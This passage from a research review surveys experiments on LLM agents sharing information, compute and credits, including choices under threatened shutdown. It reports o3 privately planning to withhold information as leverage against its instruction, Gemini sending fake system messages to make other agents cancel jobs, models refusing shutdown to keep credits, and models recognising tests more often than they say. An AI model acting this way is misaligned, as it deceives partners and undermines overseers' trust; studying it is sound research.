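| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the normal game, for opposite reasons. Flash answered requests but was poor at making them or finishing tasks. OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly but didn't send what others needed. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way.

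The researchers then paid agents \$1,000 for each piece they sent. o3's output nearly tripled, which confirms that it responds to incentives. Since sending is free, any bonus should persuade a purely selfish agent to answer every request. But with a bonus worth a tenth of a task, o3 still completed only about half as many tasks as the script, so indifference to others explains at most part of its failure.

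The diagnosis of unwillingness is less convincing for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game, yet the group's output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. We would expect an unwilling agent to withhold information in both cases. The software asks every holder of every missing piece, so o3-mini may have failed to keep up with the number of messages. GPT-5-mini's output also fell, and it gained more from a three-step statement of what to do (99%) than from the bonus (75%). This suggests that part of its problem was working out how to follow the instruction.

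Withholding gains the sender nothing within one exchange, but it is not quite as pointless as Yadav and colleagues make it sound. An agent that will need other pieces later could benefit from bargaining if its partners give in. Bargaining would still violate the instruction to maximise the group's revenue, and it didn't work for o3 because its partners were copies of o3 that bargained too.

### Giving up work for another agent

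Cassel and colleagues (November 2026) studied gifts that leave the giver worse off and bring nothing in return. They tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8), pairing each model with every other and with itself. In each of three tasks, one agent holds the whole supply of a resource, which is just enough to finish its own work, and the other agent can finish nothing without a gift.

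- *GPU sharing.* The first agent has six jobs of 18 minutes in the queue for two GPUs. The second has six jobs of 3 minutes, which together take as long as one of the first agent's.
- *Software testing.* The first agent has 48,000 units of computing capacity, enough for its six batches of tests. A gift of 12,000 units would run all 12 of the second agent's batches, at a cost of one and a half of the giver's.
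- *Purchasing.* The first agent has a budget that covers its list of six items. By leaving one item unbought, it could pay for all eight on the other's list.

| Model holding the resource | GPU jobs given up | Sessions with a gift: testing | Sessions with a gift: purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 88% | 19% |
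| Kimi K3 | 18% | 98% | 4% |

Partial gifts were common in the testing task. Of the 403 agents that gave anything, 325 gave exactly 12,000 units, the most the recipient could use. This shows the models limiting their gifts to the amount that was useful, but the sharing wasn't strategic, because the recipient had nothing to send back.

In both the testing and purchasing tasks, each batch or item that the giver loses lets the other agent complete eight. An agent that puts a fixed weight $w$ on others' outcomes should therefore give in both tasks if $w$ is above 1/8, and in neither if it is below. Instead, the average rate of giving was 81% in one task and 12% in the other, and the ranking of the models almost reversed.

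The most likely reason is the wording of the tasks. In the testing task, agents are told to do what the situation calls for. In the purchasing task, they are told to complete their assigned purchases, with a reminder that any money they move to the other desk won't be available for their own items. When GPT-5.5 refused, it repeatedly cited its list of required items. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a single sentence, but it makes it hard to treat generosity as a fixed trait of any of these models.

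The recipient's name in the prompt affected how often Opus 4.8 gave. In 320 further purchasing sessions that varied both this name and the recipient's real model, Opus gave in 55% of sessions when the name was its own and in 21% when the name was GPT-5.5. The recipient's real model made no significant difference.

Whether the recipient asked probably also mattered. Grok asked for resources in only 23% of its GPU sessions as recipient, compared with at least 86% for the other models, and it received the least. Some recipients tried to take resources by cheating. Gemini tried to cheat in 61% of its GPU sessions as recipient, sometimes by sending fake system messages telling the other agent to cancel its jobs. The scheduler blocked every direct attempt to alter another agent's jobs. The researchers discarded 46 of the 500 GPU sessions because cheating or measurement errors had distorted the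 job counts. They discarded more for Gemini and Kimi than for the other models, so small differences in the GPU column don't mean much.

Most pairings had about 20 valid sessions. When the researchers repeated the purchasing task with Opus in both roles, the rate of giving was 65% across 40 sessions, compared with 45% across the original 20. They treat the repeat as confirming only the direction of the effect.

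### Credits, upkeep and identity

Perrault and Wilder (October 2026) come closer to measuring $w$ directly. They told GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 that each model instance pays 10 credits of upkeep per round and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. Each model then chose between two packages of work, which specified payments to the model and to another instance.

In one choice, both instances held 100 credits, so neither was in danger. The model could let the other instance earn 40 credits, or earn $40\beta$ credits itself. A benevolent agent values these options at $40w$ and $40\beta$, so it switches at $\beta = w$. The researchers first tested $\beta$ values of 0.25, 1 and 4, then narrowed the range around the switching point in four more rounds.

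Sol valued the other instance's credits as highly as its own when the prompt called that instance its continuation, its fork, or a model with similar goals. It valued other partners' credits less. When the prompt said that future partners would see its choices, Sol gave other instances more weight, as an agent should if generosity earns it a reputation. This is the closest these experiments come to strategic sharing, although no future partner ever appeared. GLM responded similarly. Fable valued credits equally for nearly every partner, and publicity hardly changed its choices, which suggests that it shared out of concern for others rather than because it expected a return.

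The prompt could also make the models selfish. When one version of the prompt described the test as part of training and the reward as the number of credits a model accumulated, Sol and GLM became much less cooperative, and Fable began to favour its own copies over other models.

In another choice, the model held 9 credits, one short of its upkeep. It could earn 1 credit and survive, or earn nothing and let the other instance have 10,000. Sol often accepted shutdown when the other instance was called its "continuation" but almost never when it was called a "fork", although the two descriptions otherwise meant the same thing. Fable usually accepted shutdown, whoever the other instance was. In the reverse choice, where it could earn 100 credits by letting the other instance shut down, it usually refused, but less often if that instance had spent its spare resources on video games.

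Some models noticed that the situation was artificial. GLM mentioned a test or simulation in 19% of ordinary responses and Fable in 4%. When the prompt said that this was an evaluation, only 46% of GLM's responses and 29% of Fable's mentioned it, and Sol's almost never did, so the models probably recognized the situation as artificial more often than they said so. Cassel and colleagues found such remarks in fewer than 1% of transcripts from their more realistic tasks, but that figure may also understate how often models recognized a test.

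Models may also behave differently in games they recognise. Cassel and colleagues report that in *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), frontier models defected by default in social dilemmas unless they had a mechanism such as contracts. A model might give the textbook answer to a Prisoner's Dilemma, then hand over a quarter of its computing capacity when the same conflict is presented as office work. Perrault and Wilder expect current models' behaviour to change with the framing and doubt that results from one setting will predict behaviour in another.

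### Unfamiliar partners in Concordia

In most of these experiments, agents meet copies of themselves or one other model. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the Melting Pot protocol to text-based worlds. Concordia is a simulator in which a game master determines the outcome of each action an agent attempts. The paper reports on a contest at NeurIPS 2024 with five settings: friends choosing a pub, haggling, negotiations to form a state, a labour dispute and a reality show.

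Entrants wrote only the code around the language model, such as its memory and observation processing, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. They practised on public scenarios and then faced new ones with unfamiliar partners, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as a lone visitor. The partners included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm.

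The contest can't show whether an agent would stop sharing when it should, because Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent does well only by finding mutual gains. Gift Refinements, by contrast, includes groups of consumers with whom an agent does best by never giving.

### Has anyone located a threshold?

Sharing should start to pay at a definite point, such as a one-in-three chance of repayment in Gift Refinements. To see whether language models switch there, an experimenter has to vary a payoff in small steps and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Most of these studies tried only one or two values:

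| Study | What the researchers varied for language models | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | Jobs per round | 12 and 6 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Growth rate of the fish | 0.2 and 0.6 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Bonus per piece sent | \$0 and \$1,000 |
| Cassel and colleagues | Cost of stopping one agent's abuse of another | Range from 0 to 200 unreviewed conversations |
| Perrault and Wilder | Credits a model gives up for another's 40 | Adaptive search |

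Gupta and colleagues tested many closely spaced combinations of growth rate and fine, with 100 runs per setting, but their agents followed simple numerical rules. Larger fines generally helped those agents survive when fish grew at a moderate rate, though the effect was not linear. The comparison of altruistic and selfish agents is hard to interpret because the text says altruists punish more, while the parameter list gives selfish agents the higher probability of punishing.

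Cassel and colleagues had Opus 4.8 moderate conversations between agents, and varied how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in. Opus always stepped in when that number was below three, and did so less often as it rose. This pattern covers only the three of six test conversations in which the number made a difference. Opus was giving up coverage of other conversations rather than food.

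The thresholds Perrault and Wilder found in their search are properties of the model under a given prompt. They measure how much a model will give up for another agent, not whether it detects when sharing starts to benefit itself.

To measure when a model starts giving, an experimenter could give it the rules of Gift Refinements and a partner that repays one token with a known probability. A model that maximises its own points should start giving when that probability passes 1/3 if gifts triple, or 1/2 if they double. Twenty sessions per setting would be too few, because a measured rate near 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 sessions. Each setting would also need several wordings, including some that don't resemble a known game, and a separate question asking the model to work out which choice earns more. If a model answers that question correctly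 but still gives at the wrong rate, faulty arithmetic is not the cause.
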